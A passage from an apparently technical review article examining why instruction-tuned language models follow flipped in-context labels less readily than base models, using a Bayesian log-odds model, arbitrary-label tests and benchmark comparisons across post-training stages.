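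The mixture formula gives rates of label-following for the other five datasets. The base model followed the flipped labels more often than the Instruct model on four of them, by 65% to 53% on SST-2, 61% to 52% on IMDB, 32% to 12% on QQP and 81% to 39% on ETHOS. The widest of these gaps is for hate speech (ETHOS), as it was for Falcon. On MRPC the Instruct model followed the flipped labels more often, by 68% to 40%, but its behavior on that dataset is odd in any case, since it did worse with eight correct demonstrations than with none.

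The QQP results also show that demonstrations can convey useful information even when their labels are wrong. Measured against the true labels, both models scored about 40% with no demonstrations. Eight flipped demonstrations raised the base model to 60.1% and the Instruct model to 71.6%. Presumably the examples clarified the task or the answer format, and the models then judged the questions as usual.

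### A metric that can only be zero

The "semantic override rate" of zero, which Krishna Kumar offers as his main evidence against label-following in small models, follows from its definition. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $y^*$ for the true label and $\phi$ for the rule that flips it, the rate is

$$P\big[\,\hat{y} = y^* \ \text{and}\ \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\,\big].$$

Since $\phi(y^*)$ never equals $y^*$, even a model that reversed every label perfectly would score zero.

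The paper's introduction describes the metric differently, as counting predictions that are correct under the inverted mapping. The paper does measure this, but calls it prompt alignment. On SST-2, prompt alignment is 62.6% for the base model, ten points higher than for the Instruct model.

Eight demonstrations are also too few to show that a model can't learn the reversed rule. The base model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations to 37.4% with eight, and it might have fallen further with more. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) used up to 32 demonstrations with base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Scored against the flipped labels, all the models did better with demonstrations than without. That improvement is easy to achieve, because a model that uses labels in their ordinary sense starts far below chance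 on this scoring. It still shows that flipped labels can affect the predictions of even very small models, but the paper tested no Instruct versions.

### An instruction that contradicts the demonstrations

Krishna Kumar's prompts have a problem that affects the comparison between the base and Instruct models more directly. Each prompt begins with an instruction, such as "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG", that stays the same when the demonstrations are flipped. The flipped demonstrations therefore contradict the instruction.

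A tuned model will label a positive review POS, and so score well against the ordinary labels, if it gives the instruction more weight than the examples or if it has a stronger prior about the word "POS". The base model may treat the instruction as another line of text. The difference between the two Llama models could therefore come from stronger priors, closer instruction following, or both.

Testing this would require running the same flipped demonstrations without the instruction, which may have happened by accident with some of the IMDB prompts. The software kept only the last 2,048 tokens of each prompt, and IMDB reviews are often several hundred words long, so many prompts with eight reviews probably lost their opening instruction. The base model still followed the flipped labels more than the Instruct model did on IMDB, by 9 percentage points, compared with 12 on SST-2. This is weak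 evidence, since the paper doesn't report how many prompts lost the instruction.

The Falcon and PaLM prompts had no instruction, so obedience to one can't explain those results. That makes them better evidence about priors, even though the models are older.

The prompt format adds another uncertainty. Krishna Kumar used the same prompts for every model and doesn't mention a chat template. In Liu's test with a single repeated label, using the chat template reversed the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Results from plain prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves as an assistant.

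Some newer work puts priors in conflict with examples without using wrong labels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could count correctly in edited pictures, such as one of a peacock with three legs. The models often gave the usual number. Sixteen correctly labelled examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on such pictures by 27 points and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary ones. Because these labels are correct, a prior that prompts are correct would not lead a model to discount them. The result suggests that a current model can override a strong prior when the examples are believable. The study included no base models, so it doesn't show how much tuning matters.

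### Which stage of training is responsible?

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't show which stage of post-training changed its behavior. No flipped-label test found from 2025 or 2026 separates the effects of supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on the same base model. None compares a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, with its base model. The newest flipped-label comparison of a base model with a post-trained one is Gao and Gao's, which found that the relative influence of demonstrations and word meaning hardly differed between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B.

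Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closest to separating the effects of the training methods, although they steered models with instructions instead of demonstrations. They trained models to favor one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. They used supervised tuning on three models, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and, on GPT-4.1 mini, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. All three methods made the models harder to steer, and more training increased the effect. The amounts of training aren't comparable across methods, so the experiment can't rank them.

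These models usually also failed when asked which answer expressed the other view. Dierking and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could no longer recognise the view, not that they recognised it and refused. That would resemble lost ability more than a stronger prior. But the recognition test offered the same two answers as the training questions, so a model that had learned to always pick one kind of answer would also fail it. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, so they had kept at least part of the ability.

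The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are well suited to this question, because the institute publishes a copy after each stage. Two papers used OLMo 2 to measure other ways in which a prompt affects a model:

- *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) measured whether a move written in the prompt becomes more likely to appear again. In the version with 1 billion parameters this tendency to copy fell most at the DPO stage, and afterwards it was no longer clearly present.
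- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well the version with 7 billion parameters could recall information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised tuning, and then barely changed.

To follow flipped labels, a model presumably has to find the relevant demonstrations and then copy their label. Based on these figures, supervised tuning could help with the first step while DPO weakens the second. That is speculative, because the two papers used different model sizes and neither tested labels. Reinforcement learning may also have its own effect. In the second paper, a base model's recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, applied without earlier tuning.

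*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model, that could be used for a proper test. Two training lines each include a model saved after supervised tuning, another after DPO and a third after reinforcement learning. Six other models received only reinforcement learning. One of the two lines consists of reasoning models, which the researchers ran both with and without their written reasoning. Giving all 13 models the same flipped-label and foo/bar prompts, with no instruction at the top, would show at which stage label-following changes and whether the ability to learn new labels changes with it.

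## A Bayesian model of the three explanations

A paired comparison can't show whether tuning strengthened a model's prior expectations or weakened the influence of the demonstrations. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the probability of a hypothesis, can be used to express each of the three explanations as a change in a particular number and to work out which experiments would tell them apart. The approach assumes that language models behave at least roughly as if they followed Bayes' rule, which researchers dispute.

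### The log-odds formula

Suppose that whoever labeled the demonstrations in a prompt used one of two rules. The ordinary mapping pairs praise with "positive", and the flipped mapping pairs it with "negative". Suppose also that the labeler makes a mistake with probability $e$ under either rule. A glowing review is then labeled "negative" with probability $1-e$ under the flipped mapping and $e$ under the ordinary one. Each such demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the flipped mapping by $(1-e)/e$. If one label in five is a mistake, the odds quadruple each time.

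Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. After $n$ flipped demonstrations, the log-odds in favor of the ordinary mapping are

$$L_n = L_0 - n\,w\,\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the log-odds before any demonstration, and $w$ is the weight the language model gives to each demonstration. Exact Bayesian reasoning has $w = 1$, and a lower value means the model updates less on each demonstration. Once $L_n$ drops below zero, the flipped mapping is more probable and the model should start to follow it.

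The three explanations change different parts of the formula:

- **Stronger semantic priors** raise $L_0$.
- **An expectation of benign prompts** can raise $e$, so that contradictions count as slips. It can also make deliberate flipping seem less likely in the first place, which raises $L_0$.
- **Lost learning ability** lowers $w$.

Without the allowance for slips ($e = 0$), a single contradictory demonstration would rule out the ordinary mapping, however strong the prior. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) presents a related probabilistic model, in which a language model can use examples either to retrieve a known task or to learn a new one, and lists its assumption of noiseless labels as a limitation.

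### A worked illustration

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves. Each entry is the number of flipped demonstrations needed to make the flipped mapping the more probable one.

| Prior probability of flipping | $e=0.1$, $w=1$ | $e=0.2$, $w=1$ | $e=0.4$, $w=1$ | $e=0.2$, $w=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| One in a million | 7 | 10 | 35 | 40 |

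A 1% prior on flipping means odds of 99 to 1 against it. With $e = 0.2$, three demonstrations multiply the odds of flipping by 64 and four multiply them by 256, so it takes four to make flipping more likely than not. A one-in-a-million prior takes ten, because $4^{10}$ is just over a million. Making the prior 10,000 times smaller therefore adds only six demonstrations. Doubling the assumed rate of slips to 0.4 has a larger effect, raising the number needed with a 1% prior from 4 to 12.

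The prompts in the PaLM comparison had 32 demonstrations, and Flan-PaLM still mostly kept to the ordinary labels. At $e = 0.2$, that many demonstrations multiply the odds of flipped labels by $4^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, so if only the prior had changed, it would have to be implausibly strong. Each of the other explanations also needs extreme values on its own. For ordinary labels to remain more likely after 32 demonstrations, given a 1% prior on flipped labels, $e$ would have to exceed 0.46, which is close to treating the labels as random, or $w$ would have to be below about 0.10. Much less extreme values are enough in combination. With a one-in-a-million prior and $e = 0.4$, ordinary labels remain more likely through 34 demonstrations.

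This argument against the prior assumes that the thirty-second demonstration counts as much as the first, which is probably wrong.

### What flipped labels alone cannot separate

The formula contains three unknown numbers, but a flipped-label experiment can determine at most two. Testing a single prompt length gives one value of $L_n$, which could reflect a high starting point or slow learning. Testing several lengths gives the starting point $L_0$ and the slope, $w \log\frac{1-e}{e}$, but not $e$ and $w$ separately, because they affect only the slope. A model that reads many labels as mistakes ($e = 0.4$, $w = 1$) therefore behaves just like one that has lost most of its ability to learn from labels ($e = 0.2$, $w = 0.29$).

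Published data often aren't enough even to separate the starting point from the slope. Krishna Kumar reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5 to 10 points of accuracy on sentiment tasks with one flipped demonstration and more than 40 points with eight. Suppose that both the Instruct and base versions can classify film reviews with 90% accuracy, and that the label-following rate from the first section's mixture formula equals the probability of the flipped mapping. The Instruct version's film-review results then imply a slope of 0.3 to 0.4 per demonstration and a prior probability of flipping of 4% to 10%. For the base version, whose accuracy fell from 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations to 37.4% with eight, the same calculation gives a slope of about 0.38 and a prior of about 8%. Both figures fall within the Instruct version's ranges, so these results don't show what tuning changed.

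Kossen and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Falcon models were more certain than the base models on film reviews with ordinary labels. If a language model expected 40% of labels to be slips and treated its own answer as one more label from the same source, it could never give any label a probability above 60%. Tuning therefore can't simply have raised the expected rate of errors everywhere. For the benign-prompt explanation to work, the model must allow for slips in the prompt but still aim to give the correct answer itself. That would suit an assistant, since its training rewards correct answers even when the user has made a mistake.

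Testing a model without demonstrations doesn't fully reveal its prior either. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a prior by how many earlier examples it is worth. If $\alpha$ is the number of imagined examples with the usual label and $\beta$ the number with the other one, the expected chance of the usual label after $n$ contrary demonstrations is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

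The paper compares two priors that both start at a probability of 97%. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the probability falls to 23% after one contrary example and 9% after three. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only to 73% after one and 49% after three. Two language models could therefore behave the same way without demonstrations but respond very differently to them.

Dalal and Misra's calculation replaces one label with another, and they extend it to flipped labels only by analogy. If it applies there too, it weakens the case against a stronger prior. A prior worth 35 examples, with the same starting odds of 30 to 1, would still slightly favor the usual label after 32 contrary demonstrations. That prior is firm, but far less extreme than the odds of $10^{19}$ from the log-odds formula. The results differ because the log-odds formula allows only two possible rules,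 whereas Dalal and Misra's calculation, which treats the prior as imagined examples, allows any proportion of the two labels.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The table gives the expected difference between a tuned model and its base model if only one thing changed.

| What tuning changed | More flipped demonstrations | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | A sentence announcing the flip |
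|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger semantic priors ($L_0$ up) | Switch comes a fixed number of demonstrations later | No difference | Helps both models, but the gap remains |
| Deliberate flipping seems less likely ($L_0$ up) | Switch comes a fixed number of demonstrations later | No difference | Closes most of the gap |
| Contradictions count as slips ($e$ up) | Number needed grows by a constant factor | Little or no difference | Closes most of the gap, and each demonstration counts for more |
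| Lost learning ability ($w$ down) | Number needed grows by a constant factor | Slower learning | Demonstrations still add little |

**More demonstrations.** Raising $L_0$ shifts the whole learning curve without changing its slope. Suppose a base model switches to the flipped labels after 4 demonstrations on one task and 10 on another. If a stronger prior delays the switch on the first task by 6 demonstrations, it should also delay the switch on the second by 6, so the model would switch after 10 and 16. Halving the slope would instead double both numbers, to 8 and 20. This test assumes that tuning raises the prior by similar amounts on both tasks, which may not be true for a subject like hate speech.

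**Arbitrary labels.** With "foo" and "bar", $L_0$ is zero, so a loss of learning ability should be clear only in short prompts. With $e = 0.2$, four demonstrations raise the probability of the correct pairing to 99.6% if $w = 1$ but only to 64% if $w = 0.1$. After 32 demonstrations, the probability reaches 99% even with $w = 0.1$. A long foo/bar prompt could therefore hide a serious loss of learning ability that would still matter when the model has a prior to overcome.

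The effect of the benign-prompt explanation on arbitrary labels depends on which labels the model treats as mistakes. If it assigns a higher probability to labeling errors in general, it should learn "foo" and "bar" more slowly too. If it discounts only labels that contradict their ordinary meaning, it should not discount "foo".

**An announced flip.** A prompt might begin by stating that all the labels below are deliberately reversed. This lowers the log-odds for the ordinary mapping by an amount $A$, which depends on how much more likely the statement is when the labels really are reversed. A well-meaning user would rarely write it if they weren't, so $A$ should be large for a model whose prior favors benign prompts. The statement also rules out reading the labels as mistakes, so $e$ should fall and the demonstrations should become stronger evidence again. If tuning damaged the model's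 ability to learn from examples, the announcement might still work, but adding demonstrations after it would help little.

Instruction tuning complicates this test because it trains models to follow instructions, so the announcement may have a larger effect on the tuned model whichever explanation is correct. The effect of additional demonstrations after the announcement is better evidence than the overall score. Instructions may also affect models less than examples do. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict flips of biased coins, and the flips in the prompt affected the predictions more than explicit instructions about the bias did.

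### Which parameters training changes in toy models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a close relative of the log-odds formula to the learning curves of small language models, and then examined how further training changed its parameters. In their version, the expected probability of the next correct example after $n$ examples is

$$p_n = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}.$$

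The prior probability of the task in the prompt is $\rho^+$, and $\rho^-$ is that of the alternatives. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that these tasks give to each example, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns. The log-odds in favor of the alternatives work out as

$$\log\frac{\rho^-}{\rho^+} - n\,K\log\frac{P^+}{P^-},$$

which is the earlier formula with $K$ in place of $w$, and with $P^+$ and $P^-$ in place of $1-e$ and $e$.

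Arora and colleagues trained the models from scratch on artificial data. The models had the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 and up to 114 million parameters. Each training document came from one of five random processes that generate strings of symbols. A prompt contained several strings from one process, and the model had to continue in the same way. The researchers used the five processes equally often, so the true priors were equal. The fitted priors were also roughly equal, which suggests that $\rho$ measures what it should.

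For supervised tuning, the researchers trained each model further on strings from just one process. The fitted prior for that process rose abruptly once training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Smaller amounts of tuning changed the prior strongly but had little effect on the models' knowledge of the individual processes. With more tuning, the models also gave lower probabilities to typical strings from the other four processes.

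If flipped labels are like one of the disfavored processes, light supervised tuning would mainly raise $L_0$, as the stronger-prior explanation requires. Heavier tuning would also flatten the slope, because the model would no longer predict flipped examples well even after identifying the rule.

In this setting, preference training with DPO altered more of what the models had learned about the tasks than supervised tuning did. Arora and colleagues gave each model pairs of strings, with the preferred one from the favored process and the rejected one from another. This training changed the probabilities for all the processes, and even lowered them for the favored one. The learning curves also changed shape, so every formula the researchers tried fitted them less well as training continued.

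These experiments give stronger evidence that tuning changes priors than that it leaves learning ability intact. For the tuned models, the main text reports the fitted priors and the probabilities of individual symbols but not $K$, the parameter that corresponds most directly to learning ability. The strings also have no meaning, unlike a label such as "positive".

The fit is only weak evidence that the models were Bayesian. On the curves from supervised tuning, the average error was 0.070 for the Bayesian formula and 0.068 for an ordinary logistic curve. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best formula. Because other curves fit about as well, Arora and colleagues write that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

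### A belief model tested on flipped labels

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar formula to flipped labels directly. In the notation used above, their version is

$$L_n = L_0 - \gamma\,n^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is a fitted number (unrelated to Dalal and Misra's $\alpha$). When $\alpha$ is between zero and one, each new demonstration adds less than the one before. The researchers included this discount because earlier studies had found that predictions improve ever more slowly as a prompt gets longer.

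The discount greatly changes the worked numbers. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the first demonstration still multiplies the odds by 4. A 1% prior on flipping then takes 11 demonstrations to overcome instead of 4, and a one-in-a-million prior takes 100 instead of 10. Thirty-two demonstrations multiply the odds by only about 2,500, compared with $2 \times 10^{19}$ without the discount. An unusually strong prior could then explain Flan-PaLM's resistance. The value of 0.5 is only an example, but it shows how much the case against a stronger prior depends on how evidence adds up.

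The paper combines demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a language model's internal activity to shift its behavior. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in $L_0$ and demonstrations as evidence, so the two effects should add on the log-odds scale. They tested this mainly on personas, using examples that answer yes-or-no questions as a person with a certain character would.

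In the flipped-label test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified sentences from Financial Phrasebank as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels rotated. The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the probability the model gave to the flipped labels. The model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

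The correlation is limited evidence for the formula. The researchers fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others, but used the same range of prompt lengths for both. This mainly tests whether steering shifts the curve in a regular way, and tests the curve's shape less. They also fitted averages over 100 random prompts, which can hide irregular behavior on individual prompts. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so the result doesn't show which parameter instruction tuning changed.

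Steering could test whether tuning raised only $L_0$ or changed the slope. If tuning raised only $L_0$, a constant amount of steering towards the flipped labels should make the tuned model's learning curve match the base model's at every prompt length. If the slope changed, the curves would match at one length and differ at others.

The rotated-label task comes from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), a study by Agarwal and colleagues of what language models can learn from prompts with hundreds of examples. They concluded that prompts of this length could override biases from pretraining that shorter prompts could not. Their test provides little evidence about the effect of tuning because it didn't compare base and tuned models. It did show that failure with a few demonstrations doesn't imply failure with many, as any version of the formula with a finite prior and steadily growing evidence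 would predict.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian at all?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their test relies on the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a language model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If it first generates 25 more flips and then predicts the one after those, its prediction should be the same on average, because the flips it generated contain no new information about the coin.

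Most of the models passed the coin-flip tests when they generated 25 further flips, but GPT-4 did not. Failures were more frequent with 100 flips. Most models also failed clearly when the data were numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple task about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tuning alone.

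A learner can fail this test and still make predictions close to those of a Bayesian one. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that reordering the examples changes a language model's predictions, which would not happen with an exact Bayesian learner. But after 256 examples in simple tasks with two or four possible symbols, the predictions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were only 0.01 to 0.04 bits worse per prediction than the exact Bayesian answer. The researchers had mixed in a small amount of uniform guessing to prevent extreme probabilities. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires on coin flips, and that their errors came mostly from poor priors.

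Approximate agreement is enough for the log-odds formula to be useful, because it predicts large shifts between two rules. However, none of these three studies used flipped labels. Coin flips have no ordinary meaning that tuning could strengthen, so a model that updates well on them may still update poorly when familiar words contradict the examples.

Order also matters for flipped labels. Later demonstrations counted for more in Kossen and colleagues' tests, so $w$ can't be the same for all of them. When every demonstration has a flipped label, they all support the same mapping, and $w$ can stand for their average weight. But that average may change as the prompt grows, so it's risky to estimate $w$ from eight demonstrations and apply it to a hundred.

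### Why learning curves level off

The basic formula predicts that, if each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, enough flipped demonstrations will overcome any finite prior and make the model as confident in the flipped mapping as it would have been in the ordinary one. Kossen and colleagues instead found that confidence on flipped labels levelled off below its level on ordinary labels.

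Declining weights explain this gap better than a higher $e$ or a higher $L_0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a prompt has to be four times as long to provide twice the evidence, so a curve that is still rising could look flat over the last few dozen demonstrations. A higher $L_0$ can delay the rise but not stop it, and a higher $e$ can't produce the gap on its own, because expecting more slips would limit confidence equally under both mappings.

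If the weights decline faster, the curve does have a ceiling. For example, if the $n$th demonstration has weight $n^{-1.5}$, the weights of infinitely many demonstrations add up to only 2.6, so even an endless prompt would provide no more evidence than 2.6 full-strength demonstrations. With $e = 0.2$, that much evidence multiplies the odds of flipping by about 37, so a model with a 1% prior on flipping would never adopt the flipped mapping.

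A ceiling on evidence would also make it harder to distinguish stronger priors from lost learning ability. If training raised the prior above that ceiling, no number of examples would make the model follow flipped labels, even though its ability to learn "foo" and "bar" hadn't changed. Longer prompts would help show whether the evidence has reached a ceiling or is still rising slowly, but Kossen and colleagues had already filled their models' maximum prompt length.

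## Arbitrary labels and unfamiliar tasks as tests of learning ability

Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" are the most direct check on whether tuning has damaged a model's ability to learn from examples. Such damage should slow the model's learning of these labels, especially in short prompts, while a stronger prior about what "positive" means should not.

Consistent with this reasoning, Kossen and colleagues found that models learned the labels A and B more slowly than ordinary labels, which match the models' prior, but faster than flipped ones.

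A foo/bar score still depends on more than learning. The model has to identify that sentiment separates the "foo" reviews from the "bar" reviews, and instruction tuning may make sentiment easier to identify. The model also has to answer with one of the two words, which tuned models don't always do.

### "Foo" and "bar" in PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Wei and colleagues gave PaLM and Flan-PaLM prompts with varying numbers of demonstrations labeled "Foo" and "Bar". Averaged over six datasets, Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B and almost as high as PaLM-62B. This 9.6-point gain is about three standard errors, so it is very probably real. Flan-PaLM's advantage was smaller for the larger models.

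The improvement also varied widely across datasets. On the film reviews of SST-2, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 28 points and even beat PaLM-62B by 2. On SUBJ, the subjectivity dataset, it scored 23 points lower than PaLM-8B. If all these figures come from prompts of the same length, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by about 13 points on average across the other four datasets, so the overall improvement doesn't come from film reviews alone.

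Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the ability to learn a mapping from examples. They may be right, but practice on the tasks themselves could produce much of the same gain. Flan-PaLM had probably seen many sentiment tasks during tuning, but SUBJ was not in its tuning data. A model that already sorts text by sentiment needs to learn only which group is "foo". On SUBJ, the same habit might even hurt performance. The sentences all concern films, so a model could look for praise instead of opinion, but the paper doesn't test this.

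Wei and colleagues used a linear classification task that could have tested whether instruction tuning helps a model learn an entirely new mapping, but they report results only for PaLM and Codex, not for Flan-PaLM. Each input is a list of numbers, and the label depends on whether a hidden weighted sum of those numbers exceeds a threshold. Neither the inputs nor the labels have any everyday meaning, so practice with sentiment tasks doesn't help. All three sizes of PaLM could do the task with lists of up to eight numbers.

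The choice of arbitrary labels seems to matter little. The largest Codex model did about as well with numbers, letters or fruit names as with "Foo" and "Bar". The headings around the examples can matter more. When the researchers replaced "Input" and "Output" with descriptive headings such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model got worse at learning the meaningless labels on all three datasets. Descriptive headings can apparently lead a model to use some of the prior knowledge that arbitrary labels are meant to exclude. The PaLM comparison used "Input" and "Output".

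### When a model doesn't use the allowed labels

With only one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets, well below PaLM. The problem disappeared with two or more.

Failure to learn can't explain a score near zero. A model that had learned nothing and picked "foo" or "bar" at random would be right about half the time on a two-class task. To score near zero, a model has to give answers other than the two labels or choose the wrong label almost every time. Wei and colleagues suspect that Flan-PaLM gave answers outside the label set. It may have written "positive", for instance, because all its tuning had used natural-language labels.

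A score near zero at least makes the problem obvious. A milder version is easy to miss. If a model gives one of the allowed labels on a fraction $v$ of the items and is right on a fraction $c$ of those, its accuracy is

$$s = v\,c.$$

With $v = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the score is 54%, which looks like guessing on a two-class task even though the model has learned the mapping well. Scores on short prompts are the hardest to interpret, because slower learning should be easiest to see there, but the model has also seen the fewest examples of the permitted answers.

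*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) reports an extreme case from instruction-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned model scored 1.9%, while its base model scored 62.3% with worked examples in the prompt. One of the tuned model's outputs starts with the correct choice, 48, followed by pages of nonsense arithmetic. On another task, it listed both options and put a check-mark emoji beside its choice, which the scoring program couldn't interpret. A second version, tuned from the same base model to write out two examples before each answer, scored 53.3% on GSM8K, so the mathematical ability had survived tuning, though the first version's answers hid it.

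Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting how many answers were valid or by comparing only the model's probabilities for the allowed labels.

### Who wrote this message?

Kossen and colleagues took the second approach, starting with 151 private Slack messages between two members of their team. They removed 42 of little use, such as bare links and missed-call notices. The remaining 109 were mostly short remarks about meetings and travel. The models had to learn from labeled examples which person had written each message. A model may know that people differ in style, but it can't have learned these two people's habits from its training data.

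One person wrote 58 of the messages and the other 51, so always naming the first gives 53% accuracy. Every model in the study except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat this baseline, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better than smaller ones. The researchers averaged results over 500 random selections.

The scoring considered only the permitted labels, so stray answers can't directly explain the tuned model's failure. Its base model, Falcon-7B, learned the task, which makes this the clearest sign in any of the older comparisons that tuning damaged the ability to learn something new. One other possible explanation is the plain-text prompt. If the tuned model gave most of its probability to some other kind of reply, the small probabilities left for the two labels might have carried little information.

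Falcon-40B-Instruct also followed flipped labels less readily than its base model on most datasets, but it learned the authorship task, so it could still learn from examples. Beating the baseline on that task requires only some learning, however, so tuning may still have made the larger model somewhat slower to learn.

### Less meaning in the inputs

Bigoulaeva and colleagues kept the answer labels but replaced the descriptive tags on the inputs, so that "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Input 1" and "Input 2". They reasoned that if instruction tuning improves generalization, tuned models should handle the neutral tags better than base models. They report that performance fell in both kinds of model, and take this as a sign that both rely on patterns from pretraining.

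The results support a weaker conclusion, and they come from a single training run. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, neutral tags lowered the base model's score on 12 of 19 tasks and the tuned model's on 11. The median change for each model was a loss of about one point. On several tasks, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. On StoryCloze, for example, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the base model lost 20 points and the tuned model gained 12.

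The experiment is also limited evidence about learning from demonstrations, because the base model received real examples, while the tuned model received none and wrote its own before answering. The results give no reason to think that tuning makes models more dependent on meaningful tags, but the experiment doesn't measure whether models learn a new labeling rule as well as they did before tuning.

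Numerical functions remove meaning more thoroughly. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 49 input-output pairs from a randomly generated function and asked for the next output. With enough examples, the Qwen3 models' predictions often came close to those of a statistical method that had been given the right assumptions about the function. Further training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, shifted the models' predictions towards the smoother functions in the training data. The models were trained narrowly on this task rather than for general chat, but the result shows that extra training can change what kind of pattern a model expects without removing its ability to learn one.

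### Base and post-trained models in LEAPS

Most of these models are several years old and were tested on fairly short prompts. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, most of them much newer, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Only commercial models took the longest inputs, and the comparisons between base and post-trained versions cover 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Half of the benchmark's 12 tasks test pattern learning. In one, a model sees a long record of rock-paper-scissors games and has to predict how each player will choose next. In another, it sees how a simulated conference chair ranked earlier papers and has to rank new ones. The other four involve chess players, world events and two sets of market data. Each test prompt has its own observations to learn from, so a model can't rely on having seen the same examples elsewhere.

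The remaining six tasks test state tracking. The rules are known, and the model has to apply a long series of changes, such as swaps of cups that hide balls or edits to a code file. Because the model doesn't have to infer a hidden rule from examples, a loss on these tasks is weak evidence about why tuned models resist flipped labels.

Yen and colleagues report that base models generally matched or outperformed their post-trained versions in four families: Qwen3.5, Nemotron, Gemma and Kimi Linear. Reasoning models were up to one standard deviation worse. These comparisons combine the two kinds of task, and the results look different when the tasks are separated.

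The table shows the post-trained model's score minus its base model's, in standard deviations. Yen and colleagues standardized each task's scores across all models and input lengths before averaging them. One standard deviation is 28 percentage points on rock-paper-scissors but about 6 on the social-media market task.

| Post-trained model | Pattern, 8K | Pattern, 32K | Pattern, 128K | State, 8K | State, 32K | State, 128K |
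|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.47 | −0.90 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.61 | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| ProLong-8B | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −0.29 | +0.09 | +0.37 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.26 |
| Kimi Linear | +0.36 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.35 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
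| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning) | −1.75 | −1.84 | −2.24 | −0.26 | −0.73 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (reasoning) | −0.88 | −0.80 | −1.25 | +0.51 | −0.57 | −0.73 |
| Nemotron-3-30B (reasoning) | −0.71 | −0.49 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.61 | −0.58 |

*Difference from the base model, by input length in tokens. Negative numbers mean that the base model did better.*

Tuned models that answer directly show no consistent loss of pattern learning. The tuned version of Kimi Linear beat its base model at every input length that Yen and colleagues tested. Both tuned Gemma models did worse than their base models on short inputs, but the smaller one did much better than its base model on the longest inputs. Their losses were more persistent in state tracking.

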